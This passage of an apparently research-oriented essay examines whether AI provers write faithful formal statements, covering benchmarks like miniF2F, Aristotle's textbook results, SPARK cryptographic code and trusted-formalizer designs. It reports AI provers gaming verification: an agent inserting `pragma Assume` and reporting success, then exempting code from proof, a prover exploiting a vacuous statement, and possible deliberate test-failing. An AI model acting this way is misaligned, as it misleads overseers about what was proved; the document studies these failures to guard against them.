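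In a separate test, the agent wrote only a specification and some code showing that it could be met. Model auditors then looked for faults in the specifications, and 56% passed. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered some of the functions involved in the issue and left the others unconstrained. Ma and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that a specification covers all of these functions, which is narrower than its meaning here. About 4% of specifications were too weak on the functions they did cover, and about 3% excluded inputs that the program should handle. Another 13% rejected correct behavior.

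Most of these failures are best described as incompleteness. The agent seldom weakened conclusions or added assumptions, as might be expected if it were looking for an easy proof. But leaving out a function also leaves less to prove, so the audit can't rule out selection for easy proofs. When the agent also had to fix the issue, its specifications failed the audit in 92.3% of the unresolved cases and 50.5% of the resolved ones. This implies an overall failure rate of about 57%, compared with 44% when it wrote only the specification. Selection could explain the difference, but so could the agent dividing its effort between two tasks. About half of the successful fixes came with a defective specification, so a user who trusted the code because of the proof would have been right partly by luck.

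Agents do choose what is easy to prove when the rules allow it. *Vero* (2026) compares agents that must verify a given program with agents that may write their own program to meet the same specifications. In at least five cases, the agent replaced a reference algorithm with one that was easier to reason about. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original programs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because it covers only cases where the agent finished with its own program but not with the given one. In 17 other cases the reverse happened, mostly because the agent left work undone. Replacing the algorithm was legitimate because the specifications did not change and the new programs met them, but replacing a specification with one that was easier to prove would be formalization gaming.

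### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Textbook mathematics problems are much easier to state precisely than bug reports, but here too an AI prover often proves something other than the intended statement. Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* (GitHub, 2026) evaluated Aristotle on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle returned a complete, compiling proof for 97.6% of the problems but formalized only 67.3% of them correctly. For at least 30% of the problems, then, it gave a valid proof of something other than the statement in the book.

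One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number in exactly one way, using both pans of a balance. Aristotle left out "exactly one" and proved only that there is a way. For two other problems, it proved some preliminary results but never stated the theorem. The files contained no `sorry`, so they counted as complete.

All three examples look like incomplete formalizations. Difficulty probably does not explain the missing half of the weighing problem, which is a standard exercise. Discarding unproved statements would also remove almost nothing, since only 2.4% of problems lacked a proof. Aristotle must therefore have proved at least 93% of its wrong statements and at least 96% of its right ones. It might still have revised a statement during a run until it could prove it, but the final files do not show whether it did.

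Rivin has an interest in the result. He offers a competing tool, invites readers of the post to try it, and gives it a score of 97.4% on the same problems. The post does not identify who or what judged the formalizations. Three days earlier, however, he had published a smaller test, igorrivin (2026), in *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark*, with more detail. Seven models wrote statements without proving them, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results. The reported scores were far lower, with GPT-5.4 in first place at only 38.3% of 222 problems. But GPT-5.4 had returned no answer at all for 122 of them, because of technical failures. If only the returned answers count, the two tests agree well:

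| Model | 823 problems | Earlier test, share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.6% | 70% |
| Aristotle | 67.3% | not tested |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.6 in the earlier test) | 50.8% | 47% |
| Kimi (K2.5; K2 in the earlier test) | 32.7% | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 22.2% | 18% |
| DeepSeek (v3; R1 in the earlier test) | 18.5% | 17% |
| MiniMax | 16.1% | 18% |

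The agreement makes the ranking more believable, although both tests have the same author and may have the same judge. That judge could be harsh, giving only partial credit to a Gemini statement that Rivin himself calls mathematically equivalent to the problem. In the earlier test, 64 of the 317 problems had garbled text or came with the solution to a different problem, and Rivin excluded those from the 222.

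The smaller test is also useful because the models did not have to prove anything, so their mistakes cannot come from selection for provability. Claude Opus 4.6 had to formalize a claim about picking, from any convergent sequence, terms that are the partial sums of some series. It started the sums one step too early, with an empty sum, which forced the first chosen term to be zero. The resulting statement is false for any sequence that never equals zero. This mistake came from a lack of ability, and it would have left a prover with a statement that could not be proved. Five of the seven general models in the larger test scored below Aristotle, so Aristotle's one-third failure rate is not surprising even if it never distorted a statement to fit a proof.

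Rivin's January report, *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026), gives a very different impression of the same prover. DeepSeek V3.2 drafted formal statements for 80 problems, and Aristotle corrected the ones where it found errors and returned verified proofs for all 80. In the published example the corrections were harmless, such as replacing a wrong name for the absolute value. But Aristotle could edit the statements, and the report describes no check that the corrected versions still meant what the book had asked, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence of how many of the book's questions it answered.

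Omitted parts are common elsewhere too. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audits formal versions of textbook mathematics produced by three systems and rates 54%, 73% and 82% of them faithful. In the sample it examined closely, the most common fault was a Lean statement that covered only part of a multi-part textbook statement. Another recurring fault was added assumptions, which make a theorem easier to prove. But the agent also strengthened statements. In one case it found that an identity did not need the textbook's assumptions and proved it without them.

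A badly graded reward could encourage partial answers. *AIProver* (2026) describes a training reward designed to give more credit for stating the right theorem than for finishing a proof. An unfinished proof of the right theorem scores 0.50 and a complete proof of an unrelated theorem scores 0.30, but a complete proof of a theorem that half matches the question scores 0.60. A prover that cannot finish the full theorem therefore gains by dropping the part it cannot prove.

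### Definitions that the prover chose

Open research problems often require new definitions, whereas textbook problems mostly use established concepts, many of which are already in Mathlib. In *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, van Doorn, Judin and colleagues (2026) present Aristotle's solutions to eight problems from a collection of open questions in group theory. They first asked Aristotle to define any missing concepts, then to state the problem, and only then to solve it.

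Most of the statements Aristotle wrote were correct and needed little editing. The wrong ones usually involved a concept with several definitions. Aristotle sometimes picked a definition other than the intended one, and sometimes mixed features of different ones. Ambiguity seems a better explanation for these errors than selection of statements that were easier to prove, since Aristotle wrote the statements before it began to search for a proof.

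Even a correct translation could miss what the person posing the problem meant. One problem was whether Dlab groups, a family of groups whose elements have an order, have order-preserving symmetries that are not "inner", meaning that no element of the group itself produces them. Aristotle proved that they do. One of the people who posed the problem agreed that the solution was correct, but explained that he had also meant to exclude symmetries produced by elements of a larger Dlab group. That harder question is still open, and the Notebook now has a revised wording. For another problem, Aristotle's first counterexample used a commutative group. The people who posed it already knew that example and had meant to ask about non-commutative groups. Aristotle then adapted its solution to cover those too.

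A human formalizer would probably have translated the Dlab question the same way, since Aristotle followed the printed words. But there may have been a selection effect in which problems were solved. If a few of the open questions in a collection are accidentally easier as printed than as intended, a prover is more likely to solve those few. Badly worded questions will then be overrepresented among the solved ones, even if the prover translates every question faithfully.

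### Correct proofs about faulty code

A prover's omissions have more serious consequences in security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The agents also wrote most of the specifications, which a person reviewed. Some of the code was still wrong, even though the verifier proved all 49,280 facts it had to check.

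FrodoKEM, one of the programs, is an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and it comes in several sizes. The agent's code for encoding a message always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded, and the code passed the official test cases for the smallest size. Only the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the error.

Philipp discusses the FrodoKEM error as a correct proof of a wrong specification. His more precise list of results shows that the agents had proved only that the program would not crash or overflow. The specification was therefore incomplete, and the verifier never checked whether the program encoded messages correctly. The agents made a similar error in SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, where they swapped two inputs to the session key calculation. The proofs passed and the connection opened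 normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

Philipp's project also contains a clear case of selection for provability. Early on, an agent could not prove some of the facts the verifier required of ML-KEM, another encryption scheme. It inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that tells the verifier to take a fact for granted, and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned the trick. The agent later got much the same effect by marking many parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban exemptions outright, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs them. He concludes that an agent "will weaken the question rather than strengthen the code" when that is easier. Huang and colleagues gave zero reward to any output with an `assume` statement for the same reason in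 SpecRL, the training method described earlier.

The FrodoKEM error and the added assumptions need different remedies. Tests against independent software can expose a property that nobody specified, but somebody has to check the proof's assumptions to catch an added one.

### Lean code released with research papers

On Xena, Buzzard counted 38 OpenAI results whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, about 13% of the 290 released with code. His impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished, which would mean the missing theorems are unfinished work. But a deadline can still favor easier results, since those tend to be finished in time.

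OpenAI disclosed at least one subtler gap in its notes on the scope of the code. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanReviewBench* that one of the papers requires a two-dimensional geometric object, and that the Lean version leaves out this requirement.

Readers cannot count on another model to find undisclosed gaps. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, along with the definitions behind them, and asked six models whether each statement matched its source. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 56%. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied most of the reference answers and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the score partly measures agreement between two models from the same company.

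OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) criticizes a different mismatch, arguing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch is a problem for anyone who treats the Lean code as a check of the written argument. It does not by itself cast doubt on the theorem, because any valid proof of a faithful formal statement is enough to establish it.

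They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case, so no formalizing program can be right about every possible text. This limit applies to a trusted model as much as to an untrusted prover, and it gives little indication of how often either will fail on ordinary questions.

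### The case for self-formalization

These failures are a reason not to let the prover write its own statement, but a weaker formalizer also makes errors. In Rivin's ranking, the share of correct formalizations ranges from 16% to 85%, so choosing a more trustworthy model from lower on the list could mean many more accidental errors. This argument supports using the best translator, which need not be the prover. Aristotle was built for proving theorems, and two general models translated better than it did. The argument supports using the prover most strongly when the same general model is the best available at both jobs.

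Trying to prove a statement is also a good way to find its errors. In Rivin's smaller test, all seven models failed to formalize a theorem about sequences that spread evenly over an interval. The usual mistake was to divide two whole numbers in Lean without first converting them, which rounds the result down, so a fraction such as 3/5 became 0. A formalizer who only writes statements may never notice this, but a prover working with the definition would soon see that it gives absurd results.

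The results of Kim and colleagues offer some support for keeping formalization and proof together. On FOLIO, the models got 85 to 87% of answers right in one pass and 70 to 76% in two stages. The researchers suggest that the two-stage version may have done worse partly because the model wrote the axioms without knowing which answer it would later try to prove. A formalizer that knows what a proof will need can choose a more suitable way to express the problem.

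The case for letting the prover formalize its own question is strongest in new mathematics. Before Aristotle could state some of the Kourovka problems, it had to define concepts that Mathlib lacked, such as power graphs. Mathematicians also revise their definitions while they work on a proof, and often the final definition is the one that makes the theorem hold. Fixing every definition in advance would rule out some of this work, or at least slow it down. But if the prover is untrusted, the asker should worry about a definition that was adjusted until the theorem held. Where an established definition exists, a proof that the new one agrees with it can help.

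Finally, self-formalization takes little human time. Philipp estimates that FrodoKEM took about six hours of human supervision, whereas a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. The comparison rests on one developer and one program, and the FrodoKEM specification is the one that missed the encoding error. But many projects will have no formal specification if a person has to write it from scratch, and even a proof that a program cannot crash is useful.

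These advantages are greatest when the asker can read the statement and a mistake would do little harm. They also depend on the prover having no preference about the answer, and none of the experiments tested a prover that had one. Still, most of the benefits remain if the prover only proposes the statement. Van Doorn and colleagues let Aristotle draft the definitions and the problem, then corrected the parts they disagreed with, which required them to be able to tell when a draft was wrong.

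## People as formalizers

A person can act as formalizer by writing the formal statement or by approving one that an AI drafted. These two jobs go wrong in different ways, though people often describe both as keeping a human in the loop.

At the company that wants to keep its customers' records apart, an engineer who writes the specification has to define `shown`, so she has to decide whether a record hidden in a web page's source counts. If she approves a draft instead, she reads her own meaning into `shown` and may never look up the definition. She can also miss a requirement that the draft leaves out, since every line she reads may be correct. And if the untrusted prover wrote the draft, she has to read any message it put into the wording. Writing the specification herself takes longer, but she never has to see the prover's text.

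### A short statement and a long proof

The usual argument for giving either job to a person is that a theorem's statement is much shorter than its proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but has a proof that few people could check line by line. Miranda advises leaving the proof to a verifier such as Lean's kernel, so that a person only has to check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

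A formal statement can be much shorter than its proof. The Lean statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, while Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines. For the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a proof of about 43.1 million lines, while the definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600. That leaves one line to read for about every 7,700 lines of proof.

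Miranda was responding to colleagues who worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output, trust it and move on. He thinks formal proof makes the reading manageable, because a person only needs to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. He admits that the person does have to understand those, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

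Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, took a similar position before AI could write long proofs. They divide building provably safe software into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge it needs, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They want to keep the specification "in the hands of humans", with AI helping to ensure that it covers every desirable property. They then considered the code and the proof the two really hard steps. AI has since become good at both, so the specification now looks harder.

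They call it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but they may have underestimated the difficulty. Somebody has to define "access" and "valid", which means deciding whether a stolen password is valid and whether an attacker who works out a secret key from the computer's power consumption has gained access. If the definition of access covers only logins, the proof will not rule out the power-consumption attack.

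People also have an advantage that does not depend on length. In an online discussion about whether proof assistants can withstand a hostile AI, one Lean user described writing top-level statements with as little AI help as possible, so that only the user's own, "hopefully random", mistakes would affect them. A prover that writes its own statements can keep drafting until one is both wrong and provable. If a person writes the statement and has a 30% chance of getting it wrong, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 30%, however long the prover searches.

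### Errors in statements that people wrote

Some of the best evidence on how often people get a formal statement wrong comes from miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from textbooks and mathematics competitions that researchers have long used to test provers. Each problem is stated in English and in Lean. People wrote the Lean versions, although Rute (2025) suspects, in a discussion thread among Lean users called *ProverBench*, that moving the set to the current version of Lean introduced some errors.

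In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 problems and found that the English and Lean versions differed in more than half of them. They revised over 300 Lean statements and counted errors in about 40% of the originals.

Only 16 of the statements were unprovable, including one in which a missing pair of parentheses had changed the meaning of a product. About ten times as many had a Lean version that was easier to prove than the English one. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 problems as simplified and 81 as "excessively simplified".

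That is surprising if people's mistakes are random, since they should then often make a statement false. Part of the explanation may be that users notice and repair a problem that no prover can solve, but don't complain about one that is too easy. Another team had already fixed five unsolvable problems. People also simplify on purpose, or at least for convenience, because some ideas are awkward to express in Lean. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires solvers to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. The Lean version left out the second part. When Ospanov and colleagues restored it, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 2025 prover, could no longer solve the problem. Of all 81 excessively simplified problems, the same prover solved 66 in the original version and 44 in the corrected one.

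A person may write a convenient formalization without any help from the prover. miniF2F came from people with no stake in the answers, but an engineer who has to get her own program certified before a deadline may be tempted to specify only what she expects to be provable.

The 40% figure probably overstates how often the meaning was wrong, because Ospanov and colleagues judged strictly. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. In the original Lean version, (a, b) and (c, d) are two different points that satisfy both equations, and the theorem is that they are √10 apart. They class this as excessively simplified because it uses four real numbers, while the problem is about curves in a plane. Most readers would probably accept it as the same claim.

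Experts also disagree about what makes a formal statement faithful. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formalizer has to decide whether to assume that denominators are nonzero. The original Lean version of one problem with three fractions included those assumptions. Ospanov and colleagues removed them because the English problem doesn't mention them. Joseph Myers, who formalizes Olympiad problems, explains in Rute's thread that he adds such assumptions unless they are obvious, because mathematicians ordinarily take them for granted. Both choices are reasonable, but a strict reviewer could reject either.

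### An error that a prover exploited

Another miniF2F problem, `mathd_algebra_275`, contained an honest mistake that a prover could exploit. The problem says that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5, and asks for the value of the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The Lean version wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean treated 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the problem's assumption became 1 = 1/5, which is false, so the statement is vacuous.

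Thomas Zhu, another participant in the thread, reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem by exploiting this contradiction. Kimina-Prover, another prover from 2025, had not found it. Neither development team had noticed the error, although Harmonic had already corrected it in its own copy of the benchmark. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's prover had learned during reinforcement learning to recognize and exploit faulty statements. The evidence for this is thin, but Tan's prover did much the same with weak specifications when it learned to return 0 for the cowbell task.

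The randomness of human mistakes offers only limited protection. A capable prover is likely to find any error in the statement that makes its job easier, even though it did not put the error there. But human errors don't depend on the answer the prover would like to give, so a hostile prover can certify a leaky program only if the engineer happened to make a mistake that lets that leak through.

Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. Zhu recommends turning off a Lean setting that silently treats an unknown symbol as a new variable. In one problem from ProverBench, a benchmark DeepSeek released with its prover, z appears in both the assumption and the conclusion, but Lean treated the two as unrelated numbers, which made the statement false. Zhu also suggests disabling division for natural numbers and integers, so that Lean would report an error instead of rounding.

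ProverBench had a worse problem with axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. About a third of its files declared some. In one file, the English problem concerns a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The formal version declared this as an axiom, which in Lean applied to every function of that kind, including the one that is always zero. This implies 0 = 3, from which a prover can prove anything. The fix is to make the fact an assumption of the theorem.

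### An error that a reviewer missed

Approving a draft of a formal statement is less work than writing one, but even an expert can approve a bad draft. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described such a case from PrimeNumberTheorem+, a collaborative project that formalizes results about prime numbers in Lean.

Tao (2026) recounts in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that part of the project needed a certain inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, translated the written inequality into Lean. The draft compiled and looked right to Tao, and he accepted it. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, then proved the Lean statement very quickly.

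Several divisions in the statement later turned out to be divisions of natural numbers, where 3/2 is 1, so n^(3/2) had become n^1. For n = 100, Lean's value is 100 instead of the intended 1,000. Tao approved a correction that deleted the proof, and he opened a new task for the inequality the project needed. He thought he was probably at fault for not reviewing Copilot's draft carefully enough.

The statement was wrong, even though Lean had accepted it, an expert had read it, and a prover had proved it. The error was the same kind of rounding that had affected the fourth root of 11. Anyone who had evaluated the exponent in Lean would have found it immediately.

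Tao points out that a human formalizer might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove or strangely stated, whereas an AI tool may not. In older projects, whoever wrote a statement often had to prove it too, which exposed mistakes. A person who only approves statements loses that check, but she can recover some of it by noting how long the prover took and rechecking any supposedly hard statement that it proved in seconds.

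Tao considers the episode a minor delay, and he expects such errors to correct themselves as long as the final theorems are stated correctly. An intermediate result has to fit into a larger proof, so a mistake in it will show up sooner or later. But an asker's question corresponds to the final theorem, and no later step depends on that theorem, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed indefinitely.

Still, people catch many errors that automatic reviewers miss. Ospanov and colleagues had an automatic judge and Lean experts check translations of the miniF2F problems by Herald, a model that translates English into Lean. The judge, which combined two language models, rated about 97% correct, and the experts about 66%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Herald produced up to 128 translations per problem and the experts examined only the first one that compiled, whereas the judge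 seems to have had more chances to find one it accepted. When Herald produced a single translation, the judge was a little stricter than the experts on the original problems.

People can also learn to review. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, tell mathematicians that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They trained their colleagues with a game. A language model provided two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and the players had to work out which was wrong and why.

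An organization could use the same game to measure its reviewers. If they miss 2 of 20 planted errors, it should expect them to miss some real ones too. They could miss real errors at a much higher rate, because reviewers in the game know there is an error to find, and a hostile prover may write subtler errors than a model asked to plant one.

### Statements that are not short

The argument from length is weakest for questions that rest on many new definitions. A contributor proposed a statement of the Hodge conjecture for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. Buzzard explains on Xena that it needs 10,000 lines because Mathlib still lacks some of the concepts involved, such as the cycle class map, which connects the algebra of a geometric object to its overall shape. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and its 5,600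 lines of essential definitions are scattered through that library. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files, so a reviewer first has to find the lines that matter.

A person can still read the 5,600 lines of definitions. At a careful 50 lines an hour, a specialist would finish them in about three working weeks, and the 10,000 lines for the Hodge conjecture would take about five. At the same speed, the 43.1 million lines of the classification proof would take over 400 years. Miranda is therefore right that checking the statement takes far less time than checking the proof, even for a statement this long.

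The more serious problem is accuracy. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a mistake in one line out of every 1,000, independently of the other lines. A two-line statement then has a 99.8% chance of being free of mistakes, but a 5,600-line statement has only a 0.4% chance (0.999⁵⁶⁰⁰). Even if the reviewer overlooks only one mistake per 10,000 lines, the chance is about 57%. Not every mistake would change what the theorem means, but a single careful reading is not enough for a statement of this size.

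Other evidence is needed, and for the classification it is mainly the finished proof, as Buzzard argued, though a proof has limits as evidence. According to the classification, every finite simple group is on a list of 18 infinite families and 26 sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Suppose somebody accidentally defined a different group instead of the Monster. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

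A mistake that makes the list too long would not have this effect. If a faulty definition lets in some groups that are not simple, every finite simple group is still on the list. In the extreme case, a definition could let in every finite group, which would make the theorem trivial. The proof therefore gives good protection against definitions that are too narrow but little against those that are too broad. This matters because broad definitions also make the theorem easier to prove.

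Proving known facts about a definition can reveal that it is too broad. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. A faulty definition would be unlikely to pass both tests. Höhn's constructions are separate from the definitions in Tau Ceti, so his proofs do not show that Tau Ceti's are correct. But somebody could prove in Lean that the two versions of each group are the same, which would leave 11 sporadic groups unchecked, including the Monster.

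With these tests, the human reviewer can test whether a definition describes the right group by choosing facts that the group must satisfy and having the prover prove them. She needs to understand only those facts and no longer has to judge the definition from its text. For the Hodge conjecture, which has no proof, such tests may be the best check available apart from reading the formal text.

### Sharing the work of checking

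The length of a formal statement depends on both the question and the library. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line because Mathlib already defines natural numbers, addition and powers. If Mathlib gains a good definition of the cycle class map, the next person to state the Hodge conjecture will need to write less, which leaves less for reviewers to read.

A reviewed library spreads the work of checking a definition across all the statements that use it. If experts spend 100 hours on a definition and 50 later statements use it, that comes to two hours per statement. Use also tests the definition, because anyone who proves something with it may discover that it behaves oddly. Formalizers commonly try several versions of a definition and discard those that make standard theorems hard to prove. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis that volunteers used to check Alpöge's proof had already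 been through such scrutiny in Mathlib.

Formalizers still have to know what the shared definitions mean. One miniF2F problem starts with a number r whose cube root, added to 1 divided by that cube root, gives 3. The task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version used Mathlib's power function, which is correctly defined but differs from the cube root intended in the problem. At school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's function gives 1 because its definition has to fit the theory of complex numbers. A negative r can therefore satisfy the assumption without satisfying the conclusion, and Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement was false.

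A library's definitions can also change after somebody has checked them. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, encountered this problem while connecting two large Lean libraries, one of them for the classification of finite simple groups, to formalize a theorem about the Monster. Somebody has to judge whether the definitions mean what mathematicians expect, and check again after each update. Guu calls the result of skipping this work semantic debt. People build on unchecked definitions, the code continues to compile, and users lose track of which results they can rely on. Projects that reuse a library can therefore share its mistakes as easily as they share the work of reviewing it. Guu sees no alternative to trusting the judgment of maintainers and expert communities.

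AI can now produce code much faster than any community can review it. Before the largest AI projects began, *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described how maintainers cope with the library's growth. Axiom's agents averaged 1.8 million lines a day for 24 days. Miranda put the whole of Mathlib at a little over 1.6 million lines in April 2026.

In October, seven prominent members of the Lean community, including Avigad and Buzzard, responded to this flood of code in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They support large-scale formalization with AI but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They complain that many of the English and Lean versions in OpenAI's release differ in subtle or significant ways, and they consider a bad formalization of a known result worse than none. As an example, they describe a sphere-packing project that received a large amount of AI-generated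 code. The team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than discarding it and starting again, which they did with plenty of help from AI.

In *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso (2026) summarizes what the seven ask of contributors. They want people to build on libraries that humans manage, especially Mathlib, to avoid duplicating existing work, and to review additions in public. They also want projects to enforce standards from the start, because bad code meant to be fixed later does more harm than good. For an asker, avoiding duplicates may matter most, because each extra definition of a concept is another thing to check and gives an untrusted prover another version to choose from.

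The seven do not expect people to check everything. They also ask for more resources for Tau Ceti, where AI systems write the code and other AI systems look for faults in it. Their main concern is whether mathematicians can use and understand the results, and they point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic's formal proof. Someone who has to rely on an untrusted prover has a different priority. She can accept a clumsy proof, but a definition that no person has checked is a risk even in an otherwise excellent library. If human attention is scarce, it should go to statements and definitions before proofs.

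Some projects already focus on formal statements. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collects formal versions of open problems, and the Annals Challenge aims to formally state, without proving, the theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Experts can take their time examining these statements and reuse them whenever a prover's result is announced.

Most companies cannot share the work this way. A library might one day provide reviewed definitions of a programming language or a network protocol, but `belongs` and `shown` depend on how each company stores its records and what it has promised its customers. The company has to pay for that part of the specification itself, and it needs somebody who understands both the business and the formal language well enough to notice what is missing.

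## A weaker, trusted model as formalizer

A company that cannot spare an engineer to write its specification could have a model other than the prover write it. It would choose a model it trusts not to mistranslate the question on purpose, which in practice probably means a weaker one. That model may still misunderstand the question, and weaker models do so more often.

### Grounds for trusting a model

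One reason to trust a model is that it lacks the ability to cheat well. To pick a convenient formalization deliberately, a formalizer has to think of several readings of the question, work out which of them the prover could prove, and choose one that a reviewer will overlook. A model that can prove very little itself will struggle to predict what a strong prover can prove. The company can test this by showing the model pairs of statements, only one of which the prover managed to prove, and asking which one it was. A model that does no better than chance probably cannot aim its mistakes. (A cleverer model might fail the test on purpose, so the company should also look at how the model does on other hard tasks.)

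Testing gives more direct evidence. Experts write faithful statements for a set of questions, and the company compares the model's translations with theirs. If 300 tests turn up no deliberate mistranslation, the true rate is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. This assumes testers would recognize a deliberate mistranslation and that the model treats a test like a real question. The second assumption is safer for a weak model, which is less likely to notice it is being tested.

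Knowing how the developers trained the model also helps. If they never rewarded it for finished proofs, its training probably didn't teach it which statements are easy to prove. The company should keep using the exact version it tested, since further training could change the model's behavior.

However, a weaker formalizer is more likely to miss how Mathlib's definitions behave in odd cases. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked a system built on GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, to translate a textbook claim that a nonempty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The system translated this almost word for word, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the assumptions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement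 is false. A stronger mathematician would have added the condition that the matrices are invertible, which the textbook took for granted.

A weak formalizer is safer because it cannot tell which statements are provable, but for the same reason it cannot flag a statement it has written as trivial.

### From the question to an approved statement

The trusted model receives the question and the library, and writes a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. It revises the draft until Lean compiles it without errors. A separate step then compares the draft's meaning with the question and returns the draft to the model if they differ. The prover receives the statement only after it has passed both checks.

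Some systems already work in this order. *LeanFlow* (2026) describes a system that checks every statement against its source before adding it to the prover's queue. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same sequence in *FaithSieve* to find the first mistake in a proof written in English. The system breaks the proof into small steps and translates the suspicious ones. It then checks that each translation keeps the step's meaning, and tries to prove or refute those that pass. *FaithSieve* was designed to grade proofs rather than guard against a hostile prover, and it uses a single language model throughout. An asker with an untrusted prover would have to use other models to draft and check the formal statements.

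The compiler is an easy check to satisfy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) built a system that translates a paper's theorems into Lean and then judges whether they are new. In the first run, all five files were empty, and an empty file compiles. Porto then required at least one real declaration, and a model defined "congruent number" as `True`. After a stricter prompt, the model got the definition right but left out the theorem. Later, one file had a `sorry` hidden inside a definition, and another stated only one direction of an "if and only if". Porto read the seven translations that compiled in the final study and judged four faithful.

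Compiler error messages help a model translate more statements correctly, but they also lead to more wrong translations that compile. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Without error messages, 54 translations compiled, and 9 of those failed a check of meaning. With error messages, 203 compiled, and 76 of those failed. The number that passed rose from 45 to 127, so the messages were well worth having, but they also made many failures harder to notice because the compiler no longer rejected them. When the model could also look up definitions in Mathlib and search the web, the number that compiled but failed the check fell from 76 to 57, and slightly more translations passed.

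### Automatic judgments of meaning

The step that judges meaning has the hardest job in this arrangement. Researchers have tried several ways to automate it.

Wang and colleagues match the parts of the question with the parts of the Lean statement. A language model lists the premises and conclusions of the original claim and scores how well the Lean version preserves each one, from 0 for missing or contradicted to 1 for exact. It also gives an overall score h, which covers faults such as a reversed implication or swapped roles. With p for the average premise score and c for the average conclusion score, the total is

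√(p × c) × h.

If a claim has four premises and the Lean version drops one, p is 0.75. With a perfect conclusion and an overall score of 0.9, the total is about 0.78. A completely wrong conclusion makes the total zero, however good the premises are.

Two experts read 135 statements that this check had judged. It had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, so the share of faithful statements rose from 85% before the check to 89% among those it accepted. The unfaithful statements it accepted included some that were vacuous or trivial, added assumptions, or weakened conclusions, all of which can make a proof easier. The scoring may explain some of these errors, because p is an average over the premises of the original claim, so an assumption that appears only in the Lean version does not lower it directly. The check was still useful, since the share of competition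 proofs that Wang and colleagues' system graded exactly right fell from 81% to 71% when they loosened it.

A simpler method is to ask a language model whether the two versions mean the same thing. Che and colleagues found that one such judge, the open model Qwen3.5-122B, judged 84.5% of statements correctly. It did much worse on graduate-level mathematics, where it flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful and only 40 of them were. Giving the judge the results of automatic tests for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions did not improve its accuracy, mostly because it had already flagged the statements those tests exposed.

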